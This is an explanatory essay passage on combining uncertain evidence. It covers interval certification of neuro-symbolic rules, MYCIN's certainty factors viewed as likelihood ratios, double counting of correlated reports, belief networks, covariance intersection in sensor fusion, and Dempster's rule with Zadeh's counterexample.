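The hard part is carrying the limits through the reasoning. The conclusion's probability changes linearly with each input, so its extremes occur where every input is at one end of its range. In the driving example, let the probability of braking lie between 0.6 and 0.9 and that of a red light between 0.3 and 0.4, with the car in front fixed at 0.8. The rules then hold with a probability between 0.65 and 0.91, so the system passes the paper's test, which requires a lower limit above 0.5. With n uncertain inputs, there can be 2ⁿ combinations to check. Manginas and colleagues prove that finding the exact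 limits is intractable in general and remains hard even after a program has compiled the rules into a circuit.

They therefore join the networks and the circuit into one computation and push intervals through it step by step. This is fast, and it is safe because the computed range always contains the true one. But interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same quantity as unrelated. For p between 0.6 and 0.9, it puts p + (1 − p) between 0.7 and 1.3, although the sum is always 1. Because the computed range can be too wide, an input that fails the test may still be robust.

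On a task that involves adding handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the fast method certified nearly as many sums as exact reasoning over the circuit. Both certified 90.6% of the two-digit sums, while the fast method certified 76.7% of the five-digit sums and exact reasoning certified 78.3%. The lower limit for the probability of the correct sum fell from 0.871 with two digits to 0.716 with five. This is close to what repeated multiplication would give, since a limit of 0.933 per digit yields 0.87 for two digits and 0.71 for five. With changes ten times larger, exact reasoning could not finish a single five-digit case within 72 hours.

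The driving test used 3,143 frames of dashcam video and two networks with accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%. Each check took about 0.09 seconds. The method certified 96.8% of the test frames for changes of up to 0.00001 per pixel, 82.6% for 0.0001, 6.2% for 0.0005 and none for 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, four times the largest change tested. The certificates therefore do not cover rain or fog, or even the rounding of pixel values in an image file. They also do not show that the conclusion is right, because a network can misread a scene in the same way under every tiny change.

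## MYCIN's certainty factors and the problem of repeated reports

Rule-based programs were combining uncertain inputs in the 1970s, long before neural networks supplied the numbers, using estimates from doctors. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system, which is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. It advised on drugs for blood infections and for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Treatment often has to begin before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the rules used indirect signs such as the patient's age, a burn or a rash, and the program chose drugs to cover all the likely causes. MYCIN's list held 120 organisms, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on the project.

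### Why the team turned away from Bayes' rule

The specialists rarely spoke in certainties. They said that a finding "suggests" an organism or "lends credence to" it, as the team recalls in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book. The team first planned to use probabilities. Medical programs at the time often used the simple Bayes classifier, also called "idiot Bayes". For each disease, it multiplies the disease's frequency by the probability of each of the patient's findings given that disease, then picks the disease with the highest product. This assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings are conditionally independent given the disease. Heckerman notes in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that these assumptions made such systems practical to build but were often false.

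Even with these assumptions, 120 organisms and 100 yes-or-no findings would require 12,000 probabilities. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, identifies lack of data as the main practical difficulty and adds that most physicians don't think in probability ratios. They are more willing to rate the strength of evidence on a scale. MYCIN's certainty factor is such a rating, a number between −1 and 1 attached to a rule. It expresses how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion, not how probable the conclusion is.

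Some certainty factors also reflected how harmful a mistake would be. One rule suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, and the team gave that bacterium extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Nobody could check whether such a number was well calibrated, because it doesn't correspond to any frequency.

### The combining functions

MYCIN needed only a few formulas. For two rules with factors x and y:

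- If both support the same conclusion, the combined factor is x + y − xy.
- If one rule's conclusion is the other's premise, the factor for the chain is x × y.
- If a rule has several premises, "and" takes the smallest of their factors and "or" takes the largest.

Heckerman's example is a story about Mr Holmes, whose neighbour Dr Watson phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson likes practical jokes, so his call supports "alarm" with a factor of only 0.5. A call from Mrs Gibbons, who is more reliable, supports it with 0.9. The two calls together give

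0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

The rule "if alarm, then burglary" has a factor of 0.99, so the calls support "burglary" with 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94.

The formula for two supporting rules has the same form as the noisy-or, although its inputs are changes in belief, not probabilities. The "or" inside a rule works differently, so the result depends on how the rules are written. Suppose each of three findings supports an infection with a factor of 0.5, and a patient has all three. One rule that joins the findings with "or" gives the infection 0.5, while three separate rules give it 0.875. The team knew of this discrepancy and did not expect it to matter much in practice.

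### A certainty factor as a likelihood ratio

MYCIN's makers presented certainty factors as an alternative to probability. Heckerman proved that any consistent scheme for combining such changes in belief, if it treats each rule as self-contained, amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios. For a likelihood ratio L, the translation is

factor = (L − 1) / L if L is at least 1, and factor = L − 1 if L is below 1.

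A factor of 0.5 therefore corresponds to L = 2, and 0.9 to L = 10. Multiplying the two L values gives 20, which corresponds to a factor of (20 − 1)/20 = 0.95, the same result as MYCIN's formula. The two methods agree exactly for any positive factors x and y. Since 1 − x = 1/L₁ and 1 − y = 1/L₂, MYCIN's formula, 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), equals 1 − 1/(L₁L₂).

The chain formula is an approximation, though it is exact if the alarm always sounds during a burglary. If the alarm sounded in only half of all burglaries and the rule's factor stayed at 0.99, the calls would support "burglary" with a factor of 0.90 instead of 0.94.

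The translation also shows that a hypothesis with a high factor can still be very unlikely. A factor of 0.94 multiplies the odds of a burglary by about 17. Heckerman puts the probability of a burglary on any given occasion at 1 in 10,000, so after both calls it is still below 0.2%. Anyone who read the factor as a 94% probability would overestimate the chance of a burglary several hundredfold. The team defended leaving out prior probabilities by arguing that each of many competing organisms starts with a small one. But the program also used factors for yes-or-no questions, where one of the answers must start at 50% or more.

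Adams gives a case in which this omission reverses a ranking. Two hypotheses start at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the evidence raises them to 0.9 and 0.8. Under MYCIN's original definition, a certainty factor is the share of the initial doubt that the evidence removes. The first hypothesis gets (0.9 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5 and the second gets (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis has the higher factor.

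The same translation explains a repair that the team made for practical reasons. MYCIN originally totaled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one total from the other. If eight or nine rules had built up a factor of 0.999 and a single rule with −0.8 opposed them, the result was 0.199. The program treated any factor of 0.2 or less as unknown, so one contrary rule could cancel all the others. From about 1977, the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two strengths, which gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995. In likelihood ratios, the supporting evidence is 1,000 and the opposing evidence is 0.2. Their product is 200, which also corresponds to a factor of 0.995, while the old result of 0.199 corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.25.

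### A stricter assumption than simple Bayes

Multiplying likelihood ratios requires the pieces of evidence to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The simple Bayes classifier requires independence only within each disease. These conditions are the same with two hypotheses but differ with three or more. Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate the difference with a game in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*. Someone hands you one of three jars at random. Jar 1 holds one white and one black jelly bean, jar 2 holds two white ones, and jar 3 holds two black ones. You draw a bean, put it back and draw again.

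Drawing either a black or a white bean leaves the probability of jar 1 at one third, so each draw has a certainty factor of 0 for jar 1. MYCIN's formula combines the two zeros into 0, but drawing one bean of each colour means the jar must be jar 1. A simple Bayes classifier reaches the right answer because the draws are independent given any one jar. They are not independent given "not jar 1", because neither jar 2 nor jar 3 can yield both colours.

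The certainty-factor model was therefore stricter than the method its makers had rejected as unrealistic. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), Heckerman had also shown that the rules must form a tree and that real applications rarely meet these conditions.

### Three reports from one telephone call

*Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (Henrion, 1986) gives an example of evidence that is not independent. After the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, you hear on the radio that several thousand people may have died. You doubt it at first, but come to believe it when television and newspapers report the same. Two days later you learn that all the reports came from one unconfirmed telephone interview, and your belief drops again.

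Suppose each report supports the claim with a factor of 0.8, and that you gave the claim a probability of 10% beforehand.

| Reports heard | MYCIN's factor | Likelihood ratio | Probability by the formula | Probability if all share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 25 | 74% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.992 | 125 | 93% | 36% |

The formula gives 0.992 whether three correspondents investigated separately or three editors copied the same news agency report. Anyone who trusted the 93% would be wrong 64 times in 100, rather than the expected 7.

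A rule author who knows about the shared source can avoid the problem by adding an intermediate step. The reports then support "the interview took place", perhaps with 0.99 each, and the interview supports the deaths with 0.8. The result cannot exceed 0.8, however many reports arrive. In the Holmes story, the alarm is the intermediate step because both calls depend on it, and Heckerman credits the certainty-factor model with handling that case better than simple Bayes. But the author has to know in advance which sources will share an origin. The same three newsrooms may copy one agency on Monday and send their own reporters on Tuesday.

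### Why uncertain rules are not self-contained

The team valued rules because an expert could add or change one without looking at the others. This is safe for logical rules. If two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, however you learned that they are parallel (which Heckerman calls the principle of detachment) and whatever else you know (the principle of locality). In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) argue that an expert can still write uncertain rules one at a time, but the right number for each usually depends on the other rules.

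The Holmes story breaks both principles once an earthquake enters it. Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set off his alarm, turns on the radio and hears a report of one. The alarm is now more likely to have sounded, but a burglary is less likely, because the earthquake already explains the noise. Heckerman supplies all the probabilities needed to work this out:

| What Holmes has heard | Probability that the alarm sounded | Probability of a burglary |
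|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Newscast only | 12% | 0.01% |
| Both calls | 17% | 0.16% |
| Both calls and the newscast | 73% | 0.06% |

The newscast raises the probability of the alarm from 17% to 73% and cuts that of a burglary by almost two thirds. A chain of certainty factors makes a burglary more likely instead. With factors of 0.9998 from newscast to earthquake and 0.95 from earthquake to alarm, the support for "alarm" rises to 0.9975 and the support for "burglary" from 0.94 to 0.99. This multiplies the prior odds of a burglary by 80, instead of the correct factor of about 6, and puts its probability at 0.8%. Before the newscast, the same rules gave almost exactly the right answer. Detachment fails because an increase in belief in the alarm should carry over to "burglary" if it comes from the neighbours, but not if it comes from the earthquake.

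Adding a rule that lowers belief in a burglary after an earthquake, for instance with a factor of −0.7, would not fix this, because the rule would also apply if nobody had called. The table shows that a newscast alone should leave belief in a burglary unchanged, so the added rule violates locality. The rules can give the right answers only if the author writes a separate rule for each combination of observations, which means eight rules for three yes-or-no observations and 1,024 for ten.

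### Simple Bayes: extreme probabilities, often the right choice

Repeated evidence distorts the simple Bayes classifier in the same way as it distorts MYCIN. If two diseases are equally common and each of five findings favours disease A by 3 to 1, the classifier multiplies the ratios to get odds of 243 to 1, or 99.6%. But if all five findings are signs of one underlying fact, such as a fever that a nurse recorded in five ways, the correct odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. If the five findings point against A, the classifier gives A 0.4% when the correct figure is 25%. The more overlapping findings there are, the closer the classifier's probabilities move to 0 or 1.

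The classifier makes the same choice either way, because the odds stay on the same side of 1. A classifier with poor probabilities can therefore still pick the right disease. In this example, temperature scaling with T = 5 would correct the probabilities.

The choice goes wrong when the overlapping findings disagree with independent ones. Suppose three copies of one finding each favour A by 3 to 1, and an independent finding counts against A by 10 to 1. The classifier gives A odds of 27 to 10, or 73%. The correct odds are 3 to 10, or 23%. Temperature scaling cannot fix this because it never changes the choice. Even if the choice is right, a rule that acts only above 95% would act on the five copied findings.

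How often this matters depends on the rules. Henrion reports that Ben Wise tested six methods, including certainty factors, fuzzy logic and one that assumes conditional independence, on 30 small cases with one to three rules each. Wise compared the results with a full probabilistic calculation. Each method did well on some cases but none did well on all, and some methods were worse than random guessing in some situations.

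### Why MYCIN still gave good advice

Despite these faults, specialists rated MYCIN's advice highly. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student, along with the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written which, or that one came from a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN's drugs also covered the treatable organism in every case.

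The trial had only ten cases, and it tested the choice of drugs, not the factors behind it. A program can choose good drugs even when its factors are badly off, and an experiment on the same ten cases showed how far off they could be. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, who worked with the MYCIN team, rounded all the factors in the rules to coarser and coarser scales and ran the cases again. With two intervals, every factor became 0, 0.5 or 1.

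| Intervals on the scale | Cases with a changed list of organisms | Cases with a changed therapy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The therapy was stable even when the diagnosis changed, because one drug often works against many organisms. The structure of the rules also limited how much errors could grow. Chains were short and their premises were often certain, so the program seldom multiplied several uncertain factors. Many conclusions rested on a single rule, so the program also seldom used the formula for combining evidence. Adams had suggested in 1976 that short chains and simple hypotheses probably protected MYCIN, and warned that the model would not do as well in many other fields. The team agreed that there would have been reason to doubt the program if it had needed to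 name a single best diagnosis instead of a group of likely ones.

Because of the 0.2 cutoff, two clues with factors of 0.1 combine to 0.19 and have no effect, while three combine to 0.27 and can trigger further rules. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, relied on combining many such weak clues. In emails from 1976 that the team published, Clancey objected that an expert cannot judge a clue worth 0.1 apart from its context, and that some combinations might make no medical sense. Yu had also adjusted his factors to suit the cutoff and the combining formula while he was settling on a scale. Such tuning can compensate for overlapping evidence in familiar cases, but it makes each number depend on the others.

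Shortliffe and Buchanan compared MYCIN's combining method with a probabilistic model in 1975. According to Henrion, the factors for strong combined evidence were about half as large as they should have been, and in 25% of cases the program moved in the wrong direction. Understating strong evidence is the opposite of the Chernobyl error. The comparison was made before the formula for conflicting evidence changed. The old formula let one contrary rule cancel a great deal of support, which may explain part of the result. Henrion points out that other developers later used certainty factors in many new applications, apparently without testing them there.

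### Belief networks and their price

A belief network, also known as a Bayesian network, drops the idea that a rule can stand alone. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows for direct influences, usually from cause to effect. In Heckerman's network for the Holmes story, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to alarm, from alarm to each of the two calls, and from earthquake to newscast. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of any complete course of events:

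P(e, b, a, n, w, g) = P(e) × P(b) × P(a | e, b) × P(n | e) × P(w | a) × P(g | a)

The letters stand for earthquake, burglary, alarm, newscast, Watson's call and Gibbons's call. The figures in the earthquake table come from adding up the probabilities of the courses of events that fit what Holmes has heard, then taking the share that includes a burglary. This is weighted model counting with dependent symbols. No rule is needed for how the newscast affects the probability of a burglary, because the effect follows from the sum.

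Experts also find these numbers easier to supply. A physician can usually estimate how often a disease causes a symptom more comfortably than how strongly the symptom suggests the disease. These estimates are also more stable. If earthquakes became a hundred times as common, whoever maintains the network would change one number. Whoever maintains the rule system would have to notice that the likelihood ratio for "if alarm, then burglary" should drop from about 94 to about 61.

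Belief networks need more numbers and more computation than certainty factors. Holmes's network needs 12 probabilities, compared with 5 certainty factors for the same story and 63 probabilities if nothing were independent. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 entries, although assuming a noisy-or reduces this to about ten. If no two nodes have more than one path between them, a method that Kim and Pearl published in 1983 passes evidence through the network efficiently. Networks with loops are harder, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of dependent sources. Henrion proposed sampling random scenarios instead, which takes time proportional to the size of the network and gives an accuracy that depends on the number of samples. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that forcing the same dependences into rules is usually at least as demanding. Shortliffe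 himself later recommended belief networks in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, a paper he wrote with Heckerman.

A belief network corrects only for the dependences that its author draws. A missing arrow amounts to an assumption of independence, which the calculation does not test. If a Chernobyl network connects each news report directly to the deaths and leaves out the telephone interview, it multiplies the same three likelihood ratios and gives the same 93%.

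## Sensor fusion: tracking networks that count the same data twice

The builder of a belief network has to specify the dependences in advance. In a sensor network, the dependences change each time two stations exchange data, and soon nobody knows them all. In air surveillance, a typical case, several radar stations track the same aircraft. Each computes its own estimate of the position, and they exchange these estimates to improve them. Each estimate comes with a variance, the average squared error that the station expects. The variance plays the same role as a neural network's confidence, and it can be wrong for the same reasons.

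### Two stations and one aircraft

Take the position along a single line, in kilometres. Station A puts the aircraft at x₁ with variance v₁, and station B puts it at x₂ with variance v₂. If the errors are independent, the best combination is

1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂, with x = v × (x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂).

Engineers call the inverse of a variance the information, so under this rule information adds, just as the logarithms of likelihood ratios do for yes-or-no questions. With variances of 1 and 4, the total information is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, the fused variance is 0.8, and station A's estimate gets 80% of the weight. With two variances of 1, the rule averages the two estimates and gives a variance of 0.5.

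Two trackers following the same aircraft rarely have independent errors, even if their stations have never exchanged data. The usual tracking program, the Kalman filter, alternates between predicting the aircraft's position and correcting the prediction with a new measurement, but it cannot predict what the pilot will do between measurements. Suppose both stations have independent estimates with a variance of 0.2, and the aircraft then deviates from its expected course with a variance of 0.8. Both predictions miss this deviation, so each now has a variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging the predictions reduces the variance from the stations' own errors from 0.2 to 0.1 but leaves the shared 0.8 unchanged. The average has a variance of 0.9, while the formula for independent errors gives 0.5. A 95% interval based on 0.5 contains the aircraft's true position only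 about 86% of the time.

A negative correlation would make the reported variance of 0.5 too high. At −0.8, the average would have a variance of 0.1. But shared motion and shared data both raise the correlation, so a tracking network that ignores it usually becomes overconfident.

### Information that grows by circulating

The error gets much larger when stations exchange estimates repeatedly. Suppose two stations start with independent estimates of variance 1 and keep exchanging and fusing their estimates without taking new measurements. After the first round, each station correctly calculates its information (the inverse of the variance) as 2. In the second round, each receives an estimate identical to its own, and the formula adds 2 and 2 as if they were independent. The calculated information keeps doubling every round, although the true information stays at 2.

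| Rounds of exchange | Stated information | True information | Weight given to a new measurement of variance 1 | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 20% | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.1% | 33% |

After ten rounds the stated information is 512 times too high. The position estimate is still as good as it was after the first round, but it gets worse when the aircraft later turns, because the stations give almost no weight to the measurements that show the turn. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives a simulated road example of this effect. A truck and a car both track a van that turns left at a junction, and they exchange their estimates. When they combine the estimates with the formula for independent estimates, the car's track overshoots the turn.

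The same data can also reach a station by two routes. A book chapter by Noack, Sijs and colleagues, *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, describes a station A that sends its measurement to stations B and C. Each fuses it with its own measurement and forwards only the result to station D, which saves bandwidth but hides the fact that both results include A's measurement. If all three measurements have a variance of 1, B and C each send an estimate with a variance of 0.5, and D, treating them as independent, computes a variance of 0.25. The true variance is 0.375, because A's measurement makes up half of D's estimate and B's and C's make up a quarter each. The Chernobyl reports that all came from one telephone interview had the same structure.

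D could avoid the mistake if every station sent raw, labelled measurements to one centre, but this would require a lot of traffic and create a single point of failure. Stations can also send a record of their past errors along with each estimate. Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck (2021) worked out such a record in *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*, and the receiver can use it to reconstruct the correlation exactly. The record grows with every time step. For a state of four numbers (position and velocity in two dimensions), the part that covers the aircraft's unpredictable motion contains 1,600 numbers after 100 steps, whereas the estimate and its uncertainty need only 14. Preventing double counting of measurements requires further records, one for each station whose data might come back. Radtke and colleagues therefore keep only the most recent terms and replace the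 older ones with a cautious bound.

### A formula that needs no correlation

The bound comes from covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. The method aims to produce a consistent estimate, meaning one whose stated uncertainty is no smaller than the true spread of its errors. Forsling and colleagues call this property conservativeness. In more than one dimension, the uncertainty is a covariance matrix, which contains the variance along each axis and the covariances between axes. Consistency must then hold in every direction. A consistent estimate can still be a poor one, since a station that always reported a huge variance would satisfy the definition.

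The fused error is the sum of two contributions, p from station A and q from station B. For any two numbers p and q, and any weight ω between 0 and 1,

(p + q)² ≤ p²/ω + q²/(1 − ω).

The right side minus the left side equals ((1 − ω)p − ωq)² / (ω(1 − ω)), which cannot be negative. Because the inequality holds for every single pair of errors, it also holds on average, whatever the correlation. And the right side, on average, is exactly the variance that the fused estimate would have if the errors were independent and the stations' variances were v₁/ω and v₂/(1 − ω). Covariance intersection therefore inflates the two variances in this way and then applies the ordinary formula:

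1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂, with x = v × (ω x₁/v₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/v₂).

For covariance matrices, matrix inverses replace the divisions, and the same argument applies in each direction. The weights also prevent double counting, because a measurement that both estimates contain enters once with weight ω and once with weight 1 − ω, for a total weight of 1. A measurement that only one station has counts for less than it should.

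Any ω gives a consistent result, so the program can choose the ω that gives the smallest stated uncertainty, usually measured by the sum of the variances. In one dimension, this always means using the better of the two estimates and ignoring the other. If both variances are 1, the stated variance stays at 1, which is safe in the example above, where the true variance is 0.9. In the repeated exchange, the stated information stays at 1 in every round, which is half the true value instead of 512 times it.

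The method gains accuracy when the stations are good at different things. A radar usually measures distance more precisely than direction, so let station A have a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and station B the reverse. By symmetry the best weight is ½, and each direction gets

1/v = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/9 = 0.556, so v = 1.8.

The sum of the variances falls from 10 for either station alone to 3.6. Station A's east-west variance rises from 1 to 1.8 because the formula mixes in some of B's poor reading, but its north-south variance falls from 9 to 1.8. If the errors were independent, the correct variance would be 0.9 in each direction, half the stated figure. But at one possible correlation between the stations' errors, the variance from south-west to north-east really is 1.8, so the formula doesn't overstate the worst case.

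Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can guarantee a tighter bound than covariance intersection for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection is not necessarily optimal. The result can also depend on whether the estimates are fused one after another or all at once. In an example by Forsling and colleagues with three estimates, the sum of variances is 8.41 for the first approach and 7.89 for the second.

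Covariance intersection protects against unknown dependence between estimates, but its guarantee holds only if the incoming estimates are themselves consistent. If station A's stated variance is a quarter of the true one, perhaps because a miscalibrated network supplied it, the fused variance can be too small as well.

### The price of caution, and what less cautious methods must know

Covariance intersection guards against perfectly correlated errors, which seldom occur in practice. To measure the effect, Forsling and colleagues ran their junction scenario 1,000 times and divided the squared error by the stated variance. This ratio should average 1, and a higher value means overconfidence. While the van was turning, the ratio rose far above 1 for independent fusion and stayed well below 1 for covariance intersection. The position errors were similar for most of the run, so the methods differed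 mainly in their stated variance. Repeated use of covariance intersection over many time steps can also inflate the stated variance more than necessary. Forsling and colleagues note that even independent fusion may have a ratio close to 1 when stations rarely exchange data.

Every less cautious method relies on some knowledge of where the correlation comes from to get its smaller variance. For the two radars above, the stated variance in each direction would be as follows.

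| Method | What it must know | Stated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fusion | The errors are independent | 0.90 |
| Channel filter | Exactly which data the stations share | 0.90 if they share nothing |
| Separate weights | East-west errors are independent of north-south errors | 1.00 |
| Inverse covariance intersection | The correlation comes from shared data | 1.10 |
| Split covariance intersection | Which part of each error is independent (here half the variance) | 1.35 |
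| Covariance intersection | Nothing about the correlation | 1.80 |

A channel filter records what has passed over the link between two stations and subtracts it. In the repeated exchange, the second round gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, which is correct. The method works if data can travel between two stations by only one route, because a filter on one link has no record of data that arrive by another route.

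Inverse covariance intersection handles shared data that nobody has recorded. It subtracts an upper limit on what the two stations could have in common:

1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂ − 1/(ωv₁ + (1 − ω)v₂).

In the example this is 1 + 1/9 − 1/5 = 0.911, whose inverse is the 1.10. The limit is far below station A's own information because A's precise east-west reading cannot have come from B, whose reading in that direction is poor. The first proof of consistency assumed that each estimate combines one shared estimate with private data. *Inverse Covariance Intersection* (Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck, 2017) relaxed that assumption so that the shared parts need only be correlated, not identical. The proof then also covers some cases of shared process noise.

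Split covariance intersection inflates only the part of each error that might be correlated. In the first example, the two predictions each had an independent variance of 0.2 and a shared one of 0.8. With ω = ½, the shared part becomes 1.6, each variance becomes 1.8, and the fused variance is 0.9, which is correct. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to process noise that affects all the estimates equally, by fusing the estimates without that noise and adding it back once at the end. If some of the part treated as independent is in fact shared, split covariance intersection counts it twice.

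The separate weights in the table come from *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023). If east-west errors are unrelated to north-south errors, the program can give station A all the weight in one direction and station B all the weight in the other. Funk and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 16 agents and 20 targets. Ordinary covariance intersection used one weight for everything, and agent 7, near the centre of the network, gave its own estimate a weight of 0.87 and almost ignored what agent 11 sent. With a separate weight for each group of targets, agent 7 ignored agent 11's estimates only for targets about which all of agent 11's information had come through agent 7. Separate weights reduced the average position error by 33% and the result was still consistent, though the test had only 15 runs.

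The most recent variant, *Overlapping Covariance Intersection* (Pedroso, Batista and Heemels, 2026), combines partial knowledge from several sources. In the paper, vehicles locate themselves with their neighbours' help. Each vehicle keeps an upper bound on the joint error of its own and its neighbours' positions, and passes the bound on. A vehicle between two others receives several overlapping bounds, and an optimisation program searches for the fusion weights with the smallest guaranteed uncertainty. Pedroso and colleagues prove the condition for such a guarantee to exist, which is that the bounds together cover every uncertain error that affects the estimates.

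### When two reports contradict each other

None of these formulas checks whether the estimates agree. If station A puts the aircraft at 0 km and station B at 10 km, each with a variance of 1, independent fusion puts it at 5 km with a variance of 0.5. That position is five standard errors from each station's estimate, so either estimate alone would make it practically impossible. Covariance intersection with equal weights also returns 5 km, with a variance of 1. If both stations' variances were correct, their estimates would very rarely differ by 10 km, even with perfectly opposed errors, so the disagreement is strong evidence that at least one variance is wrong.

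The same problem is better known from reports about categories, such as the type of an aircraft or the cause of an illness. In the 1960s the statistician Arthur Dempster proposed a rule for combining them, which Glenn Shafer developed into a theory of evidence. A source distributes a total mass of 1 over statements and may leave part of it on "any of the options", which expresses ignorance. Dempster's rule then works in three steps:

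1. Multiply each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and give the product to whatever the two statements have in common.
2. Add up the products of the pairs that have nothing in common. This sum is the conflict K.
3. Discard the conflict and divide the remaining masses by 1 − K.

If two sensors each assign 0.8 to "airliner" and leave 0.2 unassigned, they do not conflict, and the rule gives "airliner" 0.96, as the noisy-or does. The rule therefore also requires independent sources.

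Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published a counterexample in 1979 in which two doctors examine a patient. The first is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. The second is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance.

| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor | Product | After dividing by 1 − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
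| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The conflict K is 0.9999. After the division, the rule assigns certainty to a tumour, although both doctors considered it very unlikely. The result would be the same if both doctors had been certain of a tumour.

Defenders of the rule, including Rolf Haenni, reply that the conclusion follows from what the doctors said. The first ruled out concussion completely and the second ruled out meningitis completely, so if both are right, only the tumour remains. Bayes' rule gives the same result if the diseases are equally common and the opinions are independent, because when every mass is on a single option, Dempster's rule also multiplies the probabilities and rescales them. On this view, the mistake is assigning a probability of zero, since no doctor can rule out a disease with complete certainty.

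Shafer's remedy was to discount the sources. If each doctor has a 1% chance of being unreliable, the program multiplies all the masses by 0.99 and moves the remaining 0.01 to "any of the options". Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and leaves 0.5% on "any of the options". The tumour gets 1.5%, compared with 100% without discounting.

Other researchers changed the rule instead. Zadeh had objected to the third step, which removes all trace of the conflict. Ronald Yager's version moves the conflicting mass to "any of the options", so 0.9999 of the mass in the example represents ignorance. Philippe Smets left the conflicting mass unassigned, as a sign that something is wrong with the sources. Both versions warn the user but give little help in choosing a treatment. Discounting is more useful if someone can estimate how reliable the sources are.

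### A confidence near zero as a veto

Exact zeros are not necessary for this effect. Suppose each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a small probability, and the program multiplies and rescales as before:

| Probability each doctor gives the other's diagnosis | Combined probability of a tumour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 34% |
| 0.001 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% |

So the conclusion depends mostly on the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, which ordinary calibration tests cannot detect. That difference would change the expected calibration error by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and checking it directly would take several hundred thousand labelled cases with such scores.

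Neural networks easily produce extreme scores. A difference of 21 between two logits gives the weaker class a probability below one in a billion. Suppose nine independent detectors each report a pedestrian with a probability of 0.9, and a tenth reports a probability of 10⁻⁹. With even prior odds, the first nine give odds of 9⁹, about 387 million to 1. The tenth lowers the odds to 0.39 to 1, a probability of 28%, so it outweighs the other nine combined. If it reports exactly 0, the combined probability is 0 however many detectors disagree. Similarly, a single premise with a probability of 0 makes the result of an "and" rule 0, and a single support with a probability of 1 makes the conclusion of a noisy-or certain.

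Methods that correct for dependence between sources still let a single zero rule out a hypothesis. Forsling and colleagues describe a counterpart of covariance intersection for arbitrary probabilities, which raises each source's probability to the power of its weight before multiplying. With equal weights, two reports of 0.9 combine to 0.9, so a copied report does not raise the combined probability. But 0 to any positive power is still 0, so the combined probability that Zadeh's patient has a tumour would still be 1. Forsling and colleagues also warn that covariance intersection's guarantee of consistency does not carry over to this general form. Temperature scaling with one T for all ten detectors does not help either, because it never changes which answer is chosen.

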